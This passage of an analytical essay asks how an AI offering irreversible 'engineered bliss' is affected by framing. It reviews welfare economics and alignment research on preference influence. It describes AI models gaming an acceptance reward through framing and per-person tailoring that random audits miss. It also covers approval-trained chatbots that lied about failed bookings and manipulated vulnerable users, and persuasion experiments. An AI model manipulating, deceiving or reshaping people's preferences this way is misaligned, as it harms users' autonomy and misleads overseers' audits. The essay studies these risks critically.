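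Now suppose the four options appear on two screens, two on each. She always picks the better available option on the first screen, and looks at the second only if nothing on the first is available. The presenter starts with ordinary life and the mild lift on the first screen. The presenter withdraws options, watches what she picks, and learns that she prefers ordinary life to the mild lift, and reversible bliss to permanent bliss. The presenter then repeats this with ordinary life and permanent bliss on the first screen, and learns that she prefers ordinary life to permanent bliss, and reversible bliss to the mild lift.

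The mild lift and permanent bliss have now each lost to both ordinary life and reversible bliss, so the best first screen shows those two options. The presenter can tell this before learning which of the two the woman prefers. Her true preferences were the same in both examples, and only her way of deciding differed.

The worst case is a person who always takes the default when choosing between two options, because an observer learns only what the default was. Benkert and Netzer show that with both her and the woman who takes the first good-enough option, an observer can't rule out any frame as worse than another, since each could be the one that gives the person what she wants.

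Even when a person's choices can reveal the best frame, finding it may take many observations. In the worst case, an observer has to watch the person under as many frames as there are possible rankings of the options, minus one. That is one frame for two options, 23 for four, and 719 for six. Benkert and Netzer's assumptions also make the task easier than it would be in practice. For example, they assume the observer already knows how the person makes decisions.

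An observer who doesn't know that would have trouble deciding how to treat the two women above, who would need different treatment. Eye movements or browsing records might show which options a person looked at before choosing. Netzer says in a University of Zurich announcement that the success of nudging depends greatly on how one thinks people make decisions, and that current science can't settle the question. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't help either, since it assumes nothing about mistakes. If two frames lead a person to different choices, the rule can't be used to judge which choice is better.

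The presenter can sometimes avoid the problem by removing the frame, for instance by asking for a yes or no with no default. But the presenter still has to mention one option first and choose words to describe both.

### Deciding what counts as a frame

All of these methods require someone to decide which differences between two versions of the offer are frames and which are differences in what is on offer, and people's answers can't settle this. Goldin and Reck make this decision when they assume separability, and Ghafouri and colleagues made it when they judged two requests about a reactor to be equivalent. Benkert and Netzer leave it to the analyst, adding that a supposed frame may turn out to matter if it gives people new information or makes it harder to switch.

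Bernheim and Rangel separate features of an option from frames by imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A car is still red if another person chooses it, so its colour is a feature. A number the buyer heard just before choosing belongs to the act of choosing, so it is a frame. By this test, permanence and the loss of contact with friends are features of bliss, while the default, the order of the options and most of the wording are frames.

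The test is less satisfying when people care about the act of choosing itself. The woman might welcome bliss that she had chosen and object to the same bliss if somebody else chose it for her. Under the test, the fact that she chose it isn't part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel defend this on practical grounds. If "chosen by her" were part of the option, a person deciding on her behalf could learn nothing from her choices, because that person could never offer her the same thing. If every circumstance counted as part of the option, no option would ever appear twice and no two choices could conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will differ on which circumstances to count.

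In Hindriks and Douven's experiment, 29% accepted an experience machine and 53% accepted a pill. If the machine and the pill are two frames for the same happiness, 38% of people who would choose the same way under both frames want it, and the share of everyone who wants it is between 29% and 53%. If they are different options, the answers do not conflict, and each percentage is the share who want that option.

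A hedonist has a reason to treat the source of the happiness as a frame, whereas Nozick had a reason to treat it as a feature of the option. Researchers who classify it as one or the other before analysing the answers have therefore taken a side in the dispute that the experience machine was meant to settle. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues more generally that such analysis must take a stand, at least implicitly, on what makes people's lives go well, and that purely hedonic accounts leave out important things people legitimately care about.

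The presenter could show the woman both versions and ask whether the difference matters to her. This is Tversky and Kahneman's test for equivalent descriptions, and it is probably the fairest one because it relies on her values and not on the analyst's. But she may never have thought about whether happiness from a pill is the same as happiness from a machine, and her answer could depend on how the presenter asks.

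## What an AI does when it is rewarded for acceptance

The methods for testing a preference assume that the presenter wants to know what the woman prefers. A developer might instead reward the AI for its acceptance rate, the share of people who say yes. This would be an easy mistake because a yes is simple to count and seems to show that people are getting what they want.

Whether people accept engineered bliss depends on how the offer is framed as well as on what is offered. An AI rewarded for acceptance can therefore raise its score by changing the frame, without offering anything people like better. Once engineers have built the procedure, the AI can change only the frame, so the best-scoring policy is to use whichever frame gets the highest acceptance rate.

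Suppose 30% of people accept permanent bliss after a plain description that says nobody can reverse it, and 55% accept after reading that it is "an end to suffering". Suppose also that engineers could make bliss reversible, which would raise acceptance under the plain description to 50%. Only reversibility would improve the offer, but an AI rewarded for acceptance would score five points higher by using the phrase, without any engineering. If the score counts silence as acceptance, an opt-out default might score higher than either.

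### Selection without an aim to manipulate

Rewarding an AI for acceptance can favor descriptions that play down or omit what puts people off, even if neither the AI nor its developers aim to manipulate anyone. Suppose the developers write twenty descriptions in good faith, show each to a random group, and keep the one that leads the most people to accept. If permanence puts people off, the winner will probably mention it briefly or leave it out, even if its writer only wanted a shorter text. Training by trial and error selects in the same way, because the AI's replies vary at random and training makes the replies that led to a yes more common.

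The AI can also go wrong without any selection, by ignoring how its own wording contributed to an answer. Suppose 30% of people want bliss. After a plain description, 90% of them say yes, and so do 10% of the people who don't want it, perhaps because they misread the offer. A yes is then nine times as likely from someone who wants bliss as from someone who doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. Out of 100 people, 27 who want bliss and 7 who don't say yes, so someone who accepts has a 27 ÷ 34, or 79%, chance of wanting it.

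Now suppose the AI switches to a more persuasive description. Again, 90% of the people who want bliss say yes, but so do 60% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is now 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the chance that someone who accepts wants bliss is 27 ÷ 69, or 39%. An AI that still used the old ratio would put that chance at 79%.

The error grows if the AI also uses the answers to estimate how many people want bliss. The persuasive description wins 69% of people. Under the old assumption that 90% of those who want bliss and 10% of the others say yes, an acceptance rate of 69% implies that 74% of people want it. Starting from 74% instead of 30%, the AI would read the next yes as 96% likely to be sincere, and the true figure would still be 39%. (All of this assumes that each person either wants bliss or doesn't. If someone forms the preference while answering, there may have been nothing for her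 yes to reveal.)

### A different description for each person

An AI that talks to people one at a time can describe bliss differently to each of them. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 would accept bliss only if the AI called it a treatment, another 30 only if it called it an end to suffering, another 30 only if it called it a reward for a hard life, and 10 would refuse under all three descriptions. If the AI gave everyone the same description, 30 would accept. If it could tell which description each person responds to, 90 would accept, though each of them would have refused under the other two descriptions. Even if it matched only half of those 90 correctly, 45 would accept.

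Under Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule, bliss isn't better than ordinary life for any of these people, because the ninety give conflicting answers and the ten prefer their ordinary lives. Someone reading the AI's records would get the opposite impression. If the ten who always refuse are spread evenly, each description goes to about 33 people, and 30 of them accept. An auditor would see 90% acceptance for all three descriptions and might conclude that wording makes no difference, even though it determines the answer for ninety of the hundred people.

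Goldin and Reck's method can't correct these records, because the AI doesn't assign descriptions independently of how people would choose. If it assigned them at random, acceptance would fall to 30% for each description, which would at least show the effect of the matching. The presenter would still have to ask some people more than once to learn that a different 30% accept each one.

Developers of existing chatbots already lack this kind of evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken people's control over their own lives, and the thumbs-up ratings people gave them. It had no data on how the same people would have rated a different reply, so the ratings alone can't establish that people preferred the replies they got. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting models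 to individuals, but warns that a model familiar with someone's biases could find the framings "most likely to overcome resistance". It uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually reshapes a person's wishes toward its own ends.

There is also a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn by watching people choose. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results and sometimes misperceives them. Suppose an option works 20% of the time, but she counts half of its failures as successes. To her it seems to work 20% + ½ × 80% = 60% of the time. She chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if the option really worked 60% of the time, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell the two apart, however long the record.

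Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect confirmation bias, where people discount bad results because they already expect good ones. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The proof assumes a particular way of learning from results, and the test can fail for the simpler bias in the example. There is also no equivalent test for a choice that a person makes only once.

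### When the AI changes the preferences it is scored on

In the cases so far, the AI's wording has changed people's answers. It may also change what they want, and bliss itself would certainly do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R is normally fixed.

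In the dynamic-reward version, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so different versions of one person can give the same step different scores, and someone has to decide which version's score to use.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories and scores the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one 100. By the third showing, his total is positive. No policy is best under both his original and his later preferences, because he would originally want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show him them, even if he stopped believing.

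The table lists four ways of choosing whose score counts. Carroll and colleagues match them approximately to existing training methods. The last column applies each objective to the woman who has refused bliss but would be delighted with it once she was in it.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Similar existing methods | What it encourages with the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Recommender systems trained on long-run engagement | Moving her into bliss if her later delight outweighs her present objection |
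| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback | Moving her into bliss, since she will approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Learning a model of someone's preferences, then optimising for it | Leaving her alone, and keeping to her refusal if she later changes her mind |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Recommender systems trained on the next click | Whatever wins a yes in this conversation |

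Under the real-time objective, an AI can score higher by overriding the woman's refusal if it plans far enough ahead, even though the objective may look the fairest because it lets each version of her judge her own life. Suppose she scores a year of ordinary life at 6. She would score the first year of bliss at −20, because she has refused it, but the person she becomes would score every later year at 10. Over seven years, bliss totals 40 and ordinary life 42, but over eight years, bliss totals 50 and ordinary life 48.

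Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which one action changes a person irreversibly. If her long-run average score after the change would be higher than the best average she could reach without it, the real-time objective favours changing her, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. Permanent bliss meets the condition on scores almost by definition.

A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives, because an AI can't learn a strategy that takes longer than the period it is scored on. But some influence raises the score within a single step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can correct this, because the loss of trust eventually lowers the score. An AI scored on acceptance has the same one-step incentive, since it is rewarded as soon as the woman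 says yes. A longer horizon wouldn't help here, because people in permanent bliss would have no complaints to lower the score.

The initial-reward objective protects the woman's refusal, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can give strange results in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI scored by his original preferences would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable. This objective can also lock in a person's early views. Retraining the AI on new answers may not help, because by then the person may have come to endorse what the AI did.

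Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including several that they designed or adapted to limit influence. Each can either encourage influence that people would object to or make the AI so cautious that it may often do nothing. They use tiny examples and assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences, so their results show that these failures are possible but not how often they happen.

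They also point out that the mathematics can't show which influence is wrong, since the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. Given the same scores, a hedonist might compare the woman to a patient who refuses a cure out of fear, while Nozick might compare her to Bob. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that an AI's influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable" in itself, so developers need some standard for judging changes in preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers the proposal to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more. That proposal helps when someone changes her mind because she has learned something, but less when her values simply change, since the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

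Two other papers describe how the problem could spread through a population. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) observes that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI an incentive to make people more alike. A population in permanent bliss would be among the easiest to satisfy. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies the loop in which language models learn from human preference data while their output influences the preferences they will learn from next. With bliss, people would hear the description the AI favours, repeat it to one another, and then give answers that the AI treated as independent support for it.

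### What training on approval has produced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to influence users in harmful ways when training rewards them for approval. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta that already behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on each round of ratings, then repeated the process.

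Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. A therapy chatbot encouraged users to pursue drugs or violence when they said they wanted to. A booking assistant whose software had failed told users that their tickets were booked, or tried to talk them out of the trip. An advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of things like smoking, because its simulated users gave higher ratings after trying them. Nobody told the model to do any of this. When Williams and colleagues let it write private reasoning before replying, they found some signs of strategy, but mostly reasoning that justified whatever the training had rewarded.

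In another experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged only them, and behaved properly with everyone else. This resembles the matching of descriptions to people, and an auditor who sampled conversations at random would usually miss it. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

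All of the users were simulated, and the vulnerable ones were described as gullible or overdependent. Real people give fainter signals, so the 2% figure isn't a forecast. But developers have seen milder problems with real users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes a plan to train directly on predictions of when users would give a thumbs-up. The team decided that the predictions were unsuitable. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to leave clarifying questions unrated, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. An AI trained this way to offer bliss might stop asking the woman what she thinks she would lose.

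### Experiments on steering people

In several recent experiments, chatbots steered people toward something the researchers had chosen, but nobody has tested whether an AI can talk people into permanent bliss.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), an experiment from the University of Bayreuth, gave people a choice with a correct answer. Participants first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers tracking the same index. One charged 2 units per contribution and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any market gains or losses, someone contributing 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first provider and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. The second is therefore better for that person however the market performs, but the first is better for someone contributing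 45 units.

Some participants then talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. In a separate test, the same model identified the better provider 99% of the time. Other participants got advice from people who earned £2.50 if the participant chose a particular provider.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, and in some groups they told the chatbot to persuade readers to pick one of these. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people faced imaginary problems about money or emotional conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a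 neutral assistant, and others to one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option.

| Experiment | What researchers counted | No steering | AI steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues, chatbot promoting the better provider | Chose the better provider | 63.7% | 87.2% |
| Greubel and colleagues, chatbot promoting the worse provider | Chose the better provider | 63.7% | 34.4% |
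| Salvi and colleagues | Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| Sabour and colleagues, money | Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional conflicts | Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% |

Sabour and colleagues give two figures for how often the neutral assistant's users made harmful switches about money, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, so the true rate is uncertain. Users made more harmful switches about money than about emotional problems even with the neutral assistant, and the hidden instructions added about 30 percentage points for both. The study's conclusion that people are easier to sway about money is therefore true of the overall rate, but not of the increase from the hidden instructions. Adding established psychological tactics to the instructions made little difference to users' choices, so the hidden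 goal was enough to sway them.

People seldom noticed the steering. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the book experiment, 22% of readers reported noticing any bias when the chatbot openly urged them toward sponsored books, compared with 15% when the researchers told it to hide its intent. With its intent hidden, 40.7% of readers still chose a sponsored book.

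The evidence on warnings is mixed. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that their bank provided the chatbot and could earn a bonus from their choice, without saying which choice, and this hardly changed the effect of the advice. Salvi and colleagues warned some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Of these readers, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and label. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment on persuasive conversations, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive.

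Salvi and colleagues also let readers swap their book for a dollar. Readers persuaded by the chatbot kept their books about as often as readers who had used an ordinary search engine. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, the readers may have been just as happy with them as with other books. But keeping the books doesn't show that they would have chosen them without the persuasion. Likewise, if the neighbour were satisfied with bliss, that wouldn't show that he would have chosen it without being persuaded.

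The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters with world titles. All could win cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

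In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the volume of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When they limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. This kind of persuasion could be good for people if the claims were true, but inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. We therefore can't tell from an acceptance rate whether the people who said yes had learned something true.

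### From small choices to a permanent one

Participants in these experiments risked at most £1, a small investment payoff or the choice of an e-book, and Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems. People facing a permanent change would probably take longer, consult friends and resist more firmly. Those who choose to take part in online studies may also respond differently from people who would rather not talk to a chatbot. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect on the woman than a jump from 22% to 61%.

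High stakes don't always remove framing effects, though. The default on a real legal document moved the share of Halpern's patients who chose comfort by 34 percentage points. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also slightly larger with people who knew less about the issue, and everyone knows little about what permanent bliss is like. The woman might talk to the same AI for months, while the persuasion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes or less.

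The persuasion mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for opinions and donations, but if an AI offers permanent bliss, the effect has to last only until the woman accepts.

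The Bayreuth chatbot did harm, but it also raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better provider. An AI might similarly help people who would benefit from bliss to overcome a fear of change. But the researchers could calculate which provider was better, and no similar calculation exists for the woman's choice. The experiments make it likely that an AI rewarded for acceptance could turn a good number of refusals into acceptances, but they don't show how many.

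### When an AI answers for the person

The woman might ask an AI assistant of her own to read the offer and advise her, or even to reply for her, but the assistant could be easier to sway than she is. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, adapted a task designed for people and added defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and other nudges. Cues that slightly changed people's choices had larger effects on the models tested, for better and for worse. Having the models reason step by step, or giving them examples of human choices, didn't reliably help. Some newer reasoning models came close to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computing power.

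An earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), found that people accepted the default significantly less often than most of the models did. People accepted good and bad defaults equally often. Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never accepted the default. Models can therefore be oversensitive to defaults in either direction, so two assistants reading the same offer could give opposite advice.

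Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found similar results in online shopping. They had 17 models choose between pairs of products in over 80,000 trials, sometimes adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product's page. In a comparison group of 30 people, such lines moved choices by 9.9 points. Prices, ratings, the order of the products and the added lines all affected the models more than the people, in some cases by over 90 points. Newer models may behave differently.

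These results also matter for how developers test the offer. Testing descriptions of bliss on simulated people would be cheap and put nobody at risk, and Williams and colleagues trained their model in much the same way. But if simulated people react to wording more strongly than real ones, the tests would exaggerate each description's effect and might select the one that best sways language models. If the woman then had her assistant read the offer, the assistant would be the kind of reader the developers had tested it on.

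## Rules for an AI that has to present the offer

A developer who stops rewarding an AI when people accept still has to decide how the AI should word the offer, which life it should mention first, and what it should do if someone doesn't reply. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler think nobody could follow an instruction to present the offer neutrally.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

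Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put something first. She could choose the foods she thinks are best for customers, the foods most likely to make them obese, or the foods they would choose on their own, or she could order the foods at random. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the random order or the one most likely to make customers obese. Opponents of paternalism would want her to give customers what they would choose on their own, but she can't do that if their choices depend on the order. Sunstein and Thaler therefore argue that she should start the line with the foods she thinks are best for customers and leave them free to take something else. They call this libertarian paternalism and conclude that "a form of paternalism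 cannot be avoided".

An AI that presents the offer of bliss has to mention one life first and choose words for both, but it doesn't have to aim at a result. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. A cafeteria director who shuffles the dishes every morning influences what people eat without trying to, so the shuffling isn't paternalistic by that definition.

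Suppose 40% of people accept bliss when the AI mentions ordinary life first, and 50% accept when it mentions bliss first. If the AI tosses a coin for each person, about 45% will accept. The order still decides the answer for at least ten people in every hundred, so the coin doesn't make the order harmless. But the AI can no longer use the order to get a particular result, and anyone who compares the two groups can see how much the order matters. People disagree about which life is better, so leaving the order to chance makes more sense here than in a school cafeteria, where it seems silly because everybody agrees that apples are better for children than cakes.

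Sunstein and Thaler also claim that if the arrangement significantly affects what customers select, the customers have no true preferences. This goes too far, because in the coin example up to ninety people in a hundred may give the same answer in either order. The order effect is evidence that some people lack a settled preference, but not that everyone does.

The presenter can also make the offer more neutral by requiring a yes or a no, which removes the default, and by giving both wordings when two wordings state the same fact. Sunstein and Thaler object that forcing people to choose is paternalistic too, because some would rather not choose, but that is a small drawback when the choice is permanent. The presenter can then randomise the frames that remain. No version will be perfectly neutral, but some will determine far fewer people's answers than others, and a developer can look for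 those.

### Requiring a yes under every reasonable frame

The most cautious rule is to give someone bliss only if they accept it under every reasonable frame, meaning every frame that includes all the relevant facts. The rule protects people whose answers depend on the description, such as someone who would accept a "treatment" but refuse "an end to suffering".

The rule works badly if the list of frames is long. Suppose mistakes are independent, and the neighbour really wants bliss but answers no by mistake 5% of the time. He has an 86% chance of saying yes under three frames in a row, 60% under ten, and 36% under twenty. Someone who would rather refuse, but says yes by mistake 5% of the time, has about one chance in 8,000 of accepting three times in a row. A short list therefore gives nearly all the protection. Someone has to choose the list before seeing any answers, because a presenter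 who could add frames later could keep going until the neighbour said no.

Carroll and colleagues propose a similar but stricter criterion for AI systems in general. An AI's plan passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the plans that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing plan is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. Their criterion applies across different states of mind, whereas the frame rule applies across different presentations of the offer.

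The table shows how this could work for the neighbour. The numbers are invented scores for each option.

| The neighbour's state of mind | Ordinary life | Permanent bliss | A week of bliss that ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| After a friend has argued against the offer | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| In permanent bliss | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The AI should offer an option only if the person would never score it below ordinary life. Permanent bliss fails this test because he would score it below ordinary life after talking to his friend. A week of bliss passes, so the AI should offer it. If the friend's arguments had lowered the week's score from 7 to 6, only ordinary life would pass.

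Doing nothing always meets the criterion, since it is as good as itself. Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion to recommend inaction in many real cases, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this is its main drawback. They add that if no action is clearly good, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

Both rules favour the life a person already has, which can look like a frame too. Two people might give the same conflicting answers, one in ordinary life and one already in bliss. If the AI acts only on a consistent request for change, both stay where they are, and their lives differ only because they started in different places. The reversal test is meant to expose this pattern.

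A better defence of caution is that someone living an ordinary life can still choose bliss later, while permanent bliss rules out every other choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the woman would want bliss if she fully understood it. Each year of bliss would be worth 10 points to her if she wanted it and −10 if she didn't, compared with 0 for a year of ordinary life. If she has thirty years to live, putting her into bliss now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 300 = 60 points on average. If another year of questions would reveal what she wants, waiting is worth 0.6 × 290 = 174.

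Caution is the better choice here because the decision is irreversible and more can be learned, so the argument for it doesn't give the present state any special weight. Caution is the worse choice when either condition fails. If the woman had one year to live, acting now would be worth 2 points and waiting would be worth nothing. If more questions would never reveal what she wants, waiting would only use up years she might have spent in bliss. The rule therefore does the most harm to people who are dying or in severe pain, and a presenter who adopts it should shorten the process for them.

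### Steering people toward what is best for them

Sunstein and Thaler would choose the presentation that leaves people best off. They point out that people often choose badly when they lack experience. A chess novice playing an expert would make better moves with a few hints, and people probably choose better among ice cream flavors than among medical treatments. On this view, a woman who has never felt bliss needs more help than most people. Steering can also work, as it did when the Bayreuth chatbot promoted the better provider.

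But the AI would first have to know which life is better. A hedonist would have it describe bliss as an end to suffering, Nozick might have it stress what the woman would lose, and both would be following the rule. Sunstein and Thaler admit in a footnote that evidence alone won't settle questions that depend on contested values, such as whether to marry young, and they decline to take sides on what welfare is.

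One proposed rule is to decide by a cost-benefit analysis that measures how outcomes turn out for people, instead of how much they would pay for them. Permanent bliss wins almost by definition if the analyst measures only how people feel, but it may lose if the analyst also measures friendship or achievement.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what they call privileged reward, where a developer picks one set of preferences as the correct one and judges everything by it. They don't object if that set leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can reliably pick such a set in complex settings.

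A defender could reply that the woman's own values should be the standard. Sunstein and Thaler describe inferior decisions as ones that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. This test works well for retirement savings, because an employee can check the sums and agree that she should have saved more. For bliss, complete information would include what permanent bliss is like, and nobody can give the woman that without changing the person who has to judge it. Unlimited cognitive ability would help her see the consequences, but she might still not know how much her work matters compared with her happiness.

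The second half of the policy, the freedom to choose otherwise, is also weaker here, because the woman can reject permanent bliss only before it starts. Sunstein and Thaler mention the political theorist Dennis Thompson's conditions for justified paternalism, one of which is that the intervention should be temporary and reversible. They find the list sensible in many ways, but think it neglects how defaults and frames influence people anyway. Steering the woman into taking a month to decide would meet Thompson's condition, but steering her into permanent bliss would not.

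A limited version of the rule is therefore reasonable. The AI can steer people toward steps that a hedonist and Nozick could both accept, such as reading the whole description, understanding that the procedure is irreversible, and not deciding on an especially bad day.

### Helping people build a preference

If people form a preference while answering, the presenter could help them do it well. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed this in 1993 in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, which criticised surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect something, such as a stretch of wilderness. People seldom have such a price in mind, so Gregory and his colleagues compared a good analyst to an architect who helps build a value rather than an archaeologist who digs one up.

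In their method, the analyst helps people list what matters to them, describe how each option does on each item, and decide how much weight each item deserves. The analyst then combines the scores and weights, and people check whether they agree with the result. The table applies this to the woman, again with invented numbers. She scores each option from 0 to 100 on each item.

| What matters to her | Weight | Ordinary life | Permanent bliss | Bliss she can leave |
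|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from suffering | 40% | 40 | 100 | 95 |
| Looking after her children | 30% | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Being able to change her mind | 20% | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Finishing her work | 10% | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| **Weighted total** | | **70** | **51** | **78** |

The totals suggest that she would like bliss if she could leave it. The analyst can also test how firmly she rejects permanent bliss. If the other three items keep their relative weights, permanent bliss beats ordinary life only when freedom from suffering has a weight above 54%. If she is unsure whether that weight should be 35% or 45%, the answer stays the same. If she is unsure whether it should be 50% or 60%, she hasn't yet formed a clear preference, and the AI should not act as though she had.

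The method can also introduce framing effects. The analyst's suggestions influence which items appear on the list, and the woman may give her children more weight if the list divides them into "seeing them grow up" and "being there when they need help". Adding up weighted scores also assumes that enough pleasure can make up for any loss. Two analysts could check for this by working with her separately, using lists they drew up independently. If their results agree, she has better reason to trust them.

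Doctors use a simpler version of the same idea, called a patient decision aid. This is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each treatment option and helps patients work out which matter most to them. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of such aids, with more than 100,000 participants, for the medical research network Cochrane. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than people who received usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They also more often chose the option that matched their stated values, although the evidence for this was less certain.

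These results are good evidence that aids improve understanding, but weaker evidence that they help people find out what they want. Patients often state their values while using the aid, so it could influence both the values and the choice. An aid for bliss would also lack its most useful content, the outcomes of earlier users. Someone considering knee surgery can read how earlier patients fared after two years, but nobody has tried permanent bliss. The aid could still correct misunderstandings, which were common in the experience machine surveys.

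### Judging the offer by later approval

Another approach is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad, which is one part of the framework Kanwal and Tran propose in *Constructive Alignment*. In their model, an AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, using only plans that satisfy five constraints on how it changes the person. The table shows how each constraint would apply if the AI gave the neighbour permanent bliss.

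| Constraint | What it requires | Result for permanent bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much | Probably passes, since he may want only for the bliss to continue |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person should not strongly prefer another path that was readily available | Passes, since he will be delighted |
| Bounded influence | The AI should not shift his preferences too far or too fast | Fails, if bliss transforms what he wants at once |
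| Epistemic integrity | The AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind his preferences | Depends on how the AI describes bliss |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is about what he wants, the more it should keep his options open | Fails, unless the AI is very sure |

Bliss does best on constraints that depend on the judgment of the person already in it. Reflective endorsement measures a person's dissatisfaction by his final preferences, and someone in permanent bliss isn't dissatisfied. His approval would be evidence that he had really wanted bliss if people who hadn't wanted it were less likely to approve. Suppose 30% of those who entered had really wanted it, and everyone in bliss approves. The chance that a person who approves had wanted it is then still 30%. If 1% of those who hadn't wanted it complained, the chance would rise to 30.2%.

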